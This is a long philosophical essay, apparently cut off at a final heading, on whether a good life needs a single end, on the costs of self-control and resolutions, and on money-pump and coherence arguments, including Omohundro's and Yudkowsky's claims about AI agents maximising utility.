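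Schmidtz argues that Kate need not want to be a surgeon only as a means to having a career, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. He may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but he could go on loving it after he retires. Once Kate has settled on surgery, she no longer has the aim of settling on something, and she can care about surgery for itself.

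We might still ask what justifies wanting things to live for. Schmidtz suggests that we begin with a biological drive to survive, which weakens if we have nothing to survive for. Finding things to live for therefore helps us survive, and surviving helps us pursue them. This justification is circular, but he thinks the circularity is harmless because each step is a factual claim about what helps with what. He calls the original drive a launching pad rather than a foundation, since we can leave it behind.

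Kate can compare possible ends by asking how much each would give her to live for. She also enjoys jazz guitar, but her friends call her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. An end that is too easy won't hold her attention, and one that is too large, such as ending world hunger, may only make her feel helpless. If she still can't rank her options, Schmidtz thinks she should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it. We choose a car the same way when none is clearly the best buy, because at some point further searching isn't worth it.

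This is a good argument for lasting ends, but not for a single end. Kate can grow into surgery only if she sticks with it for a while, which Plato's democratic man would never do. Schmidtz warns against taking on so many projects that we race from one to the next, but he also worries about a chess grandmaster who thinks chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to care about anything else. If the grandmaster ever tires of chess, he will have nothing left. Schmidtz admits that this doesn't always happen. The mathematician Paul Erdős had no wife, children, job or home, but he lived to 83 and published about 1,500 papers.

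### Projects and stories

In his 1976 essay *Persons, Character and Morality*, Bernard Williams argued that some commitments, which he called ground projects, give a person a reason to go on living. We want most things on the assumption that we will be alive. The translator wants healthy teeth next year if she is still around, but she wants to be around partly to finish the book and see her father through his illness. Williams concluded that it can be unreasonable to ask someone to give up such a project for the general good, because it may be what gives her any interest in staying alive.

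This makes some standing commitments very important, but doesn't make any one of them supreme. Williams says that a person's ground projects usually form a cluster, and that her life would lose its meaning only if she lost all or most of them. He doesn't require her to rank them.

Alasdair MacIntyre asks for more unity than this. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argues that we can understand what someone is doing only by placing it in a story. A man digging in his garden may be preparing for winter, taking exercise or pleasing his wife, and these are different actions even if his movements are the same. MacIntyre extends this to a whole life, whose unity he compares to that of a quest. The seeker doesn't fully know at the start what she is looking for, and learns by dealing with dangers and distractions on the way. He thinks that without some idea of what would make her whole life good, she can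 only choose arbitrarily when family, art and politics conflict.

The translator shouldn't let her mood settle the competing claims on her, but she doesn't need an idea of her life as a whole to settle them. She can put her father ahead of the choir this month because he is ill. Thinking of her life as a story may not help much, because she could tell one about a devoted daughter and another about a dedicated artist, and where she went on Thursday would depend on which she chose. MacIntyre gives her a reason to want a lasting order among her ends, but he would need a further argument to show that such an order requires a single good for her whole life.

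### What is wrong with a single aim?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls adopted the terms "dominant" and "inclusive" and explained the appeal of a dominant end: it would let a person settle any choice by asking how far each option advances that end. This method requires the end to take absolute precedence over all others. If the book is the translator's dominant end, one more page outweighs any number of visits to her father, which could count only when two options are equally good for the book. Rawls argues that people's good is varied because their aims are. He says that subordinating everything to one aim breaks no formal principle of rational choice but still strikes us as "irrational, or more likely as mad".

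Rawls thinks that vagueness often hides how extreme it is to put one end above all the others. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, held that we should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only so far as it serves God's purposes. This sounds less fanatical than living for money or power, and Rawls suggests the reason is that God's purposes are partly unknown, so many other aims can be counted among them. People find pleasure in very different activities, which may make it seem a better candidate, but pleasures differ in kind, and even two of the same kind can differ in intensity and duration. Someone who lives for pleasure still has to decide how to weigh a brief, intense one against a long, mild one.

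A defender of a supreme end might accept that it is vague. MacIver (2021), who rejects the idea that life has an overall goal, quotes Julia Annas's answer that most of us have at best a vague and perhaps muddled idea of our final end, and that ancient ethics never supposed otherwise. This vagueness makes a supreme end much easier to believe in but less useful to the translator, because "living well" is compatible with the hospital, the rehearsal and the chapter.

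Rawls doesn't show that everyone with a single aim is mistaken. Elsewhere he imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepts that counting them is his good. But this man sacrifices nothing, because he wants nothing else. Most people have other ends, which they would have to treat as worthless to pursue a single aim.

In a passage that Hardie quotes, Hobbes says there is no such greatest good "as is spoken of in the books of the old moral philosophers". He describes happiness as a continual progress of desire from one object to another, in which getting the first is only a step towards the second. He adds that people also want to make sure they can satisfy their future desires, whatever those turn out to be. That gives them a reason to save money, keep promises and stay healthy, even on days when they would rather not. So on his view, we can have good reason for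 standing commitments without a supreme end.

### Values without a common scale

A dominant end would be easier to defend if a single standard measured everything a person cares about. Joseph Raz offered a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose the translator thinks an evening with the choir is neither better nor worse than an evening on the book. Then the choir finds a slightly better conductor. If the two evenings had been equal, the choir should now be the better choice. If it isn't, they weren't equal, and there may be no scale on which to compare them.

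People like the translator may often have only a rough idea of the values, too rough to reflect small improvements. But even someone who knew both activities thoroughly could react in the same way, and nobody has said what the common scale would measure.

She can still put her ends in a reasonable order, even though their values are incomparable and she can't discover the one correct order. She can give the choir Thursdays and the book the rest of the week, and keep to this, just as Sartre's young man could have stood by a decision to stay with his mother.

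The translator might also leave a conflict unresolved for a while. Frankfurt thought that a divided will is irrational in much the same way as a self-contradictory belief. Moran answers that two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, whereas two conflicting desires can both be for something worth having. If she can't bear the conflict and leaves the choir, she may discover in June that the publisher would have given her another year. Moran adds that people can become wholehearted too easily, by ceasing to care about whatever gets in the way.

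### Lives that change direction

A lasting order among ends might still be the wrong thing to want for a whole life, as Millgram argues in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015). Crowe (2018) examines the book in *Agency in search of a function*. Millgram calls human beings "serial hyperspecializers" because we master a niche, such as a profession, along with its standards and policies, and may later have to move to another where they no longer apply. He thinks Bratman's policies suit life within a niche but can't guide the move, because nobody can form a policy about what she can't anticipate. He concludes that we are "segmented agents", with no central structure running through every segment.

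Millgram's example is a German Jewish philosopher at a university in the early 1930s. None of the policies that served his academic career will help him decide what to do when the Nazis come to power. If he gives up his old life and makes another, he is thinking for himself as fully as anyone ever does. But if an action is truly someone's own only when it has the support of his existing policies, this one isn't his, because he is abandoning those policies. Millgram suggests that in such a crisis, being able to say "that's not my policy anymore" helps a person avoid slipping back into it.

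Crowe replies that we also ask which attitudes are really a person's own in order to learn whether she is in earnest about her life. He describes three characters from nineteenth-century fiction who are not. Kierkegaard's Johannes courts a young woman as a kind of performance, takes care never to make her a real promise, and prays to the goddess Chance. The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* makes decisions once and for all and regrets them a minute later. Ibsen's Hedda Gabler, bored with her own life, treats other people's troubles as entertainment. Crowe remarks that nobody should depend on people like these.

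But all three characters avoid commitment everywhere, so they are a warning to people who have no commitments at all. A surgeon who retrains as a carpenter at fifty can be serious about both careers. Crowe doesn't claim to have rescued Bratman's theory. After discussing Goethe's Faust, who curses everything he used to pursue, Crowe doubts that philosophers will find a device to guide us between segments. His reply supports version (a), that an agent needs some standing commitment, but doesn't address Millgram's main point.

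Millgram's point counts against an order of ends that has to last a lifetime, but his examples don't show that everything changes at once. The German philosopher might have put his children's safety first before 1933 and gone on doing so in exile. That priority would have ruled out some of his choices, even though it wouldn't have settled which country to go to or how to earn a living there.

### Lives without a story

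Galen Strawson attacked a different kind of unity in his 2004 essay *Against Narrativity*. He says that some people feel that the self they are now existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future, and that many of them see their lives as stories. Others, whom he calls Episodic, lack this feeling, though they know they are the same human beings who once went to school. Strawson counts himself among them. O'Connor explains in *Idleness, Usefulness and Self-Constitution* (2013) that people who see their lives as stories may find an Episodic life chilling or empty, but that Strawson thinks Episodic people can feel guilt, take responsibility for what they have done and pursue what they think is good.

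If he is right, MacIntyre has mistaken one temperament for a condition of living well. An Episodic translator could finish her book. She would need a lasting plan and a desire for the novel to exist, but she wouldn't need to feel that the woman who signed the contract was *her* in any deep sense. She might find it harder to follow Gold's suggestion and think of herself as part of a team with her past and future selves, but she can care about the book without caring about its place in her life story. Episodic people are therefore a counterexample only to the idea that lasting commitments, and an order among them, must add up to a story.

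Someone may also lack unity and be content. Moran describes a man who cares about winning at tennis and about global warming, enjoys both Schubert and the blues singer John Lee Hooker, and takes pride in his job while dreaming of another life. He has a reason to keep his desires from undermining one another, but it is less clear why they should share a theme, unless he happens to like that kind of unity.

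O'Connor goes further and defends the idler, who drifts pleasantly without monitoring himself or trying to make anything of his life. Kant admitted that a world of people who enjoy themselves rather than develop their talents could exist, but held that no rational being could will it, because a rational being wills the development of all his abilities. O'Connor objects that this relies on a social ideal of usefulness that Kant hasn't justified. This is a good objection, and it limits what anyone can say to the idler. If he wants nothing that takes longer than an afternoon, he has little use for a standing commitment. But few people want so little, and even he may need to make sure that he can go on idling.

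### Changing one layer of a plan

People with long projects can change their minds without starting again because their plans have layers. Bratman's law student, for example, switches from criminal law to tort law. Her overall plan is to become a lawyer. Within that, she plans to specialise in criminal law, which might involve a seminar on evidence and a summer with a prosecutor. When she learns that she dislikes criminal work, she drops the speciality, along with the seminar and summer job that were part of it. But she keeps whatever depended only on becoming a lawyer, such as her general courses and her preparation for the bar examination.

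The higher plan also limits what can replace the part she drops. She can move to tort or tax law, but not to marine biology. It gives her a way to tell a sensible change from a whim, since she can ask whether the new speciality will make her a better or happier lawyer. If she changed every term, she would never qualify, so her plan to become a lawyer also gives her a reason not to reconsider her speciality too often.

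She might later leave the law and become a nurse. If she became a lawyer to help people in trouble, she has kept that end and changed only the means. If she liked the law and now prefers nursing, there may be no higher end that connects the two, and Millgram's description fits her better. Saying that she wanted to live well throughout would explain little, because it would be true whatever she did. The most useful ends for her are of middling generality, general enough to survive a change of speciality but specific enough to rule out some choices.

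The translator can use the same structure. If the novel turns out to be bad, she can abandon it for a better one and still be a translator with a book to finish. But if she looks for a better novel whenever she reaches a difficult chapter, she will end up with many unfinished translations.

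## What does self-denial cost, and when is it a mistake?

Suppose the translator sticks with the novel she is translating and turns down most invitations. Saying no takes effort, and she misses evenings she would have enjoyed. If she follows her plan too rigidly, she will also sometimes work when she should have gone out. These drawbacks can occur separately. In a remote cottage, for example, she would have no invitations to resist but would still miss out on evenings with her friends.

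### The effort of resisting

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Gul and Pesendorfer express the effort of resisting temptation as a formula. They imagine someone who wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. When she chooses a restaurant that morning, she may prefer one that serves no hamburgers, even if she would order the vegetarian dish anywhere, because she would have less to resist there.

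Each option x has two values. The first, u(x), measures how good it is by the ranking she has when nothing tempts her, and v(x) measures how tempting it is. A menu A is then worth

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

She chooses the option with the highest total of u and v, and the menu's value to her is that total minus the v of the most tempting option. If she chose the most tempting option, its v cancels out and leaves its u. If she chose something else, the value is the u of her choice minus the difference in v between the two options, which is the cost of self-control.

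Suppose working has a u of 10 and a v of 0 for the translator, and going out has a u of 4 and a v of 5.

| What she can do this evening | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Work or go out | 10 (by working) | 5 | 5 |
| Only go out | 9 | 5 | 4 |

When she can do either, she works, but resisting the temptation to go out lowers the evening's value by 5, half of what it would have been worth without the temptation. If the temptation rises to 7, she gives in, because resisting would lower the evening's value by 7 and working is only 6 better than going out. Going out then has a total of 11, and the evening is worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as if she had never had the chance to work.

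In Strotz's theory, a person has a reason to bind herself only if she expects to give in, but in this theory a translator who always resists would still gain 5 by making dinner impossible. Her preferences also stay the same from morning to evening, so no later self loses by the arrangement.

The formula also shows why a compromise can be better than perfect self-denial. Suppose she could work until nine and then join her friends for dessert, with a u of 8 and a v of 4. The total is 12, so she chooses this option. The evening is then worth 12 − 5 = 7 instead of 5, because she gets slightly less done but has much less to resist.

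Only the most tempting option counts in this model, so three invitations are no harder to refuse than the most tempting one alone. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptations might add up in real life. The model also assumes that the translator can resist whenever resisting is worth its cost. *Costly Self-Control and Limited Willpower* instead gives each person a fixed stock of willpower, which the cost of resisting cannot exceed. If the translator's stock is 4 and the cost of resisting is 5, she goes out, even though she would have done better to resist.

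### Does willpower run out?

In 1998, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that people have such a stock, and that using it for one task leaves less for the next. They called this effect ego depletion. In the classic experiments, as Levy describes them, one group did a task that required self-control, such as watching a funny film without smiling, while another did one that took effort but little self-control. Everyone then held a hand in icy water or worked on an unsolvable puzzle. The first group gave up sooner. In another experiment, depleted dieters ate more ice cream than dieters who were not depleted.

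In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of ego depletion and found an average effect (d) of 0.62, meaning that the groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But researchers publish successes more readily than failures, which can inflate such an average. Hagger then helped to organise the study reported in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), in which 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,141 people, with the analysis fixed in advance. The effect was 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

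Defenders of the theory objected that the experiment had used unusual tasks. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore asked experts on depletion to suggest tasks for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. Some participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text under easy or difficult rules, then tried to solve impossible tracing puzzles. Others wrote a story, with or without awkward restrictions, then answered questions that required careful estimation.

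Vohs and colleagues found a depletion effect of 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Their results were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of roughly 0.30, the size they had expected. This analysis excluded 30 per cent of the participants under rules set beforehand. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. On the puzzles, depleted people gave up about 27 seconds earlier, after more than 16 minutes of trying. The researchers concluded that the effect is probably small and may be zero.

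The debate has since moved to longer tasks. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), by Baumeister and colleagues, claims that the effect has now been firmly shown to replicate, particularly when the first task is long and tiring. Under its revised theory, people conserve their willpower rather than exhaust it. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues had people in several countries work at a demanding task for 30 to 40 minutes, and did find depletion. But their study used an exercise in which people must look away from a signal that suddenly appears. This strains visual processing as well as self-control, so the study may have measured ordinary tiredness.

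So the translator doesn't need to worry that refusing a biscuit at four will lead her to go out to dinner at seven. A hard day's work may still make the evening more difficult, whether or not it drains a special resource. Levy's theory is weaker, because he modelled weakness of will on ego depletion and wrote before the large replications.

### The goods she gives up

Even when refusing takes no effort, she still misses the dinner. At midnight she used to regret having gone out, but she could also come to regret staying in. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), whose title refers to being too far-sighted, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan asked people to recall a choice between work and pleasure from either the past week or five years earlier. People who had chosen work regretted it more if the choice was five years old, while people who had chosen pleasure regretted it less. Kivetz and Keinan explain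 that guilt about indulging fades, but the sense of having missed out on life grows.

These regrets don't prove that the workers chose badly. Someone who passed an exam five years ago takes the result for granted, but she can still picture the party she missed. Also, one group of people recalled recent choices and a different group recalled distant ones, and an evening that someone remembers after five years was probably not typical.

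The finding is a problem for anyone who, like Bratman, uses future regret to identify temptation. If the translator goes out, she may regret it tomorrow and be glad of it in five years. Bratman needs to say which of these attitudes counts, and the later one isn't obviously less reliable. The translator can at least ask what kind of evening she is giving up. She probably won't remember one more Tuesday at the usual restaurant, but a friend's last night before emigrating can't be repeated.

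Susan Wolf's essay *Moral Saints* (1982) describes goods that a person loses by living for an end over many years. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. If a saint spends all her time feeding the hungry and caring for the sick, she never reads novels, learns the oboe or improves her tennis. None of these matters much by itself, but someone who has no such interests seems strangely empty. Wolf describes one saint who is happy because she cares only about other people's happiness, and another who cares about the usual things but sacrifices them out of duty. Wolf finds neither an attractive model for a human life.

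Rawls thought it close to madness to subordinate everything to one end, and Wolf thinks morality is no exception. Robert Adams replied in 1984 that real saints, such as Francis of Assisi, were far from dull. The people whom a moral saint saves from starvation could also reasonably say that their lives matter more than her oboe lessons. This is a strong reply if Wolf means that nobody should live as a moral saint. It doesn't answer her point that devotion to even the best of ends can take away much of what makes a life appealing, and a translated novel is a less pressing end than famine relief.

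### Rules that become compulsive

Ainslie recommends personal rules, but he also devotes a chapter of *Breakdown of Will* to the damage they do. Once the translator bundles her evenings together, she judges each one by how it would affect her record instead of by what it is worth in itself.

Her figures from the hyperbolic model show how this can go wrong. Suppose she is so tired that an evening's work would bring her only 30, two days later, while a quiet dinner would bring her 40 at once. The dinner is better and comes sooner, so she would prefer it even if she were choosing ten days ahead, which means it isn't a temptation. At seven o'clock she values the dinner at 40 and the work at 10, so she would gain 30 by going out. But she also has nineteen more evenings to protect, and working on them is worth 34.6 more to her now than going out. If she believes that a single exception would ruin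 them all, she will give up the 30 to save the 34.6, and sit at her desk getting almost nothing done. She would not make this mistake if she thought her rule could survive an exception.

Ainslie adds that the need for sharp lines leads people to count what is easy to count, such as calories, money or hours. A translator who has to produce two pages an evening can tell whether she has finished them more easily than whether they are any good, so she may refuse to spend an evening on one difficult sentence. She also has a motive not to notice her lapses, since noticing one would weaken her confidence. Ainslie thinks that misers and people with anorexia can be victims of this sort of self-control, which an observer might mistake for unusual strength of will.

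Plato's oligarchic man is a miser of this kind. Johnstone (2020), in *Plato on the Enslavement of Reason*, follows his story from Book VIII of the *Republic*. As a boy he admires his father, who lives for honour, until a court ruins the father on false charges. Frightened and poor, the son lets the love of money replace the love of honour as ruler of his soul, with reason and spirit as its slaves. He allows reason to work out only how to turn a little money into a lot, and lets spirit admire only wealth and the wealthy.

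The oligarchic man in Plato's *Republic* works hard, avoids unnecessary spending and seems respectable. He forcibly restrains his other appetites because indulging them would cost him money. Socrates says his real character shows when he becomes the guardian of an orphan or has other people's money to spend, because he then shows no restraint. Such situations are a good test of restraint in general, since they separate people who object to an action from those who object only to its consequences for themselves.

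Some interpreters think that the oligarchic man's reason merely calculates how to satisfy appetite. Johnstone argues that it also still desires what it takes to be best, but that appetite has determined what that is. If so, the oligarchic man sincerely believes in his way of life, and his self-control helps keep him from finding out that he is wrong. He deliberates only about means. The translator would be in a similar position if her rule against reconsidering the evening's work became a rule against ever reconsidering the book.

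### Struggling and not struggling

Aristotle distinguishes the continent person, who has strong appetites for the wrong things but masters them, from the temperate person, who doesn't have such appetites. According to the encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will*, Aristotle says the continent person masters even temptations that defeat most people. But he still ranks temperance higher, because the temperate person's desires agree with his judgement.

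In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, going out has a temptation value (v) of 0 for a temperate translator. An evening when she could either work or go out is worth 10 to her, the same as an evening when she could only work, so she would gain nothing by going to a cottage or paying a fine. Because she isn't tempted, resisting takes no effort, and she has less need of a rigid rule.

We often admire people more when doing the right thing is hard for them. Philippa Foot's essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978) explains that we should if the difficulty comes from their circumstances, but not if it comes from a fault in their character. If a man finds it hard not to steal because he is poor, his honesty is all the more admirable. If he finds it hard because he always wants other people's things, the difficulty shows that he is less than fully honest.

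The translator's difficulty doesn't fit either description very well. She wants to see her friends because she likes them, which is neither a misfortune nor a fault. If she could refuse them every evening without regret, she would save some effort, but we might wonder how much she cared about them. Temperance seems a better ideal for appetites worth losing, such as a smoker's craving, than for desires that respond to something good.

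### When giving in is better

Aristotle also warns against confusing continence with stubbornness. Some people stick to their opinions because they enjoy not being persuaded, and he thinks they are no better than people who give in to pleasure. He praises Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles, for breaking a resolution. Odysseus had persuaded the young man to deceive a wounded archer, but Neoptolemus found lying so painful that he abandoned the plan.

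The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that a person can be more rational in acting against her best judgement than in following it. In Arpaly's example, Emily has always thought that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she feels restless and sad. The research doesn't use her talents, and the people who thrive there are unlike her. She notices these things and they affect how she feels, but she ignores them when she deliberates, and concludes that she should stay. One day she leaves, and thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly argues that Emily's feelings reflected her reasons better than her deliberation did.

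Emily is still irrational, because her actions conflict with her judgement. But if she had removed the conflict by staying, she would have followed a bad judgement. Arpaly separates what makes an action rational from what advice to give people. "Do what you think best" may be good advice even if following it sometimes leads people to act less rationally.

Emily may feel much as the translator does at a quarter to seven, but the translator's reluctance is a response to the approaching dinner and is gone by midnight. Emily's lasts, and she would probably still feel it if she had nothing more attractive to do. If the translator still dreads the book at breakfast, week after week, she should look for a reason for the dread before she blames her will.

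In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he ought to return Jim to his owner, Miss Watson, and resolves to do it, but when he has the chance he can't bring himself to, and he thinks he has been weak. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call cases like this "inverse akrasia", because the person does the right thing against his own judgement. On Arpaly's reading, Huck's time with Jim has made him see Jim as a fellow human being, though he has never put this into words or let it change his principles. If that is right, Huck deserves credit for what he does and isn't just lucky to have a soft heart, and with more self-control he would have done something terrible.

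An agent can also use strength of will to do something she thinks is wrong. *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao, 2017) gives an example in which Tom Sawyer dares his well-behaved cousin Mary to steal a pie. She knows she shouldn't, and doesn't even want the pie, but his teasing provokes her, so she overcomes her guilt and fear and snatches it. Mary is akratic because she acts against her own judgment, but it would be odd to call her weak-willed.

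Holton thinks revising a resolution is weakness of will only when the revision is unreasonable. He imagines resolving to go two days without water just to see what it is like, and thinks that persisting once he became desperately thirsty would be mere stubbornness. Yao responds with the example of two friends who foolishly agree to eat nothing for a week and a half. One holds out for three days, while the other gives up at ten o'clock on the first morning. Neither had a good reason to continue, but the first plainly has a stronger will. For Yao, a weak-willed person is worse than a normal adult at withstanding certain pleasures and pains, whatever the merits of the plan.

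She calls strength of will an executive virtue, like efficiency or decisiveness, which helps people carry out both good and bad aims. This seems right, and it explains why we can admire Mary's nerve and still want to punish her. On this view, strength of will also differs from success in keeping resolutions. Someone who can't resist chocolate ice cream may buy only flavours she can resist, and so keep all her resolutions about dessert. She is still weak-willed about chocolate, but she has avoided both the effort of resisting it and the lapses.

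### By what right does the earlier self decide?

Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask.

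Ulysses also told his crew to ignore what he would say later, but he knew he would be glad they had ignored him once the ship had passed the Sirens. The nobleman expects his later view to be as settled as his present one, so he can't call it a temptation or justify binding himself by saying that he will eventually approve.

Korsgaard thinks that Parfit's nobleman is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles and tries to make sure that his younger self wins. In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Garnett points out that the nobleman expects only to have different values, not to become irrational. Garnett then imagines a nobleman who believes that all noblemen owe their land to their own serfs. This nobleman can regard a later refusal to give up his land as a failure by a standard that applies to him at any age. He would still be plotting against his later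 self, but not merely because his younger self wanted something different.

Values don't gain authority from being held earlier or later in life. If earlier values had priority, a woman of forty would have to live by what she wanted at fifteen, and if later values did, nobody could ever be justified in guarding against becoming corrupt. The young nobleman needs some other reason to trust his present values more than his future ones. He might point out that wealth tends to make people conservative whether or not conservatism is correct, so the change he foresees won't come from learning anything. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but his older self could answer that students become socialists for equally poor reasons.

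His best argument may be that if justice requires him to give the peasants the land, they have a claim to it that doesn't depend on which of his opinions came first. That argument wouldn't help someone who bound himself to spend his old age as a monk, because nobody else would lose if he changed his mind. It also depends on the landowner being right about justice, and he has arranged things so that discovering he is wrong will make no difference. He could have asked his wife to refuse him if he had merely grown fond of the estates, but to listen if he had learned, for example, that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year.

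The translator faces a milder version of the question if, after years of work, she no longer thinks the novel is worth translating. Her publisher may still hold her to the contract, and readers may be waiting. But if she has thought it over on many mornings, with no dinner to tempt her away, and finishing the book still doesn't seem worthwhile to her, having once loved it gives her little reason to go on.

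## Must a capable agent have one consistent set of preferences?

If the translator stops valuing her novel and gives it up, her preferences have changed, but they need not conflict. Decision theorists object to preferences that conflict at a single moment, because a clever trader could get someone who holds them to pay for nothing. Since about 2007, some artificial intelligence researchers have predicted that a capable system would avoid such losses, and so would come to act as if it were maximising one consistent measure of what it wants. Their reasoning is mathematical, but it resembles the old argument that people without a stable end defeat themselves.

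### Paying to go in a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an example from the 1950s. A university offers a job candidate contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the higher rank seems worth $500 to her. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. The dean knows this and charges her $20 for each change of contract.

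| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | Much higher pay | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | More prestige for slightly less pay | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | More prestige for slightly less pay | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own ranking. Preferences that change with time allow something similar. Someone whose ranking flips as the evening approaches might pay in the morning to cancel a dinner and pay again at seven to restore it. The rankings of Strotz's exponential discounters never flip in this way.

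The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he claims that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else others can exploit it, meaning that it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro adds that systems able to improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

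Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the best-known version of the argument. He calls a strategy "dominated" if some other strategy does strictly better. In one example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so her strategy is dominated by making no trades. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most two. If all her trades had fitted a single exchange rate, she could not have lost apples without gaining oranges.

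Yudkowsky uses a famous experiment by Maurice Allais, in a slightly altered form, to extend the argument to gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If we set the utility of getting nothing at zero, the first preference requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

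and the second requires

0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives the opposite of the first, so no utility function fits both preferences.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether someone with these preferences gets nothing or goes on to choose between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Before the toss, her options amount to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. She prefers the second, so she pays a penny to switch to it. If she wins the toss, she prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to switch back.

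### What the argument needs

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Gustafsson tries to defend each axiom with a money pump, but most of his arguments assume other axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Axioms that Gustafsson's argument for it assumes |
|---|---|---|
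| Completeness | Between any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | None |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Completeness |
| Independence | An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the rest of the gamble is the same | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | All the others |

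He accepts that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump. The dean's trades are an argument only against circular preferences, so they don't fully support transitivity. Someone who prefers A to C, but is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

The dean's scheme also works only if the candidate treats each offer as the last. Losing to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational, so in a fair test she must know about all the offers in advance. She can then reason backwards. She knows that she would trade B for A at the third offer, so accepting B at the second would take her back to A with three fees paid. She would rather stop at C, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to A.

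The dean can get round this by changing his offers. He first offers to leave her alone with A if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer to replace A with B, and if she refuses that, he will offer to replace it with C. Accepting any offer ends the trading. At the last step she would take C, since she prefers it to A. So at the middle step she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her choice at the start is therefore between B and keeping A for $20, and she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that when each choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series, we don't have to assume that the agent would still trust her own rationality after making an irrational choice.

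But the argument assumes that the candidate should base each choice only on the options still open to her. If she resolved at the outset to refuse every offer and did so, as McClennen's resolute chooser would, the dean would get nothing. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be one. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational for her to keep A at the last step while preferring C. He also thinks that money pumps show the self-torturer's circular preferences to be irrational. He may be right that keeping to a plan doesn't make circular preferences rational. Still, a money pump can exploit someone only if they have circular preferences and don't keep to a plan.

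### Is there a theorem?

Yudkowsky wrote of a "large family of coherence theorems" behind his examples, though he added in a footnote that the examples themselves proved nothing. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the theorems that people cite. He found none showing that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

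Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects their axioms with expected utility but doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't limit what that person can prefer. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky took to be the real argument, comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

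A commenter on his post complained that one could equally deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions don't always hold. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it does not supply the missing theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

### Options that the agent cannot rank

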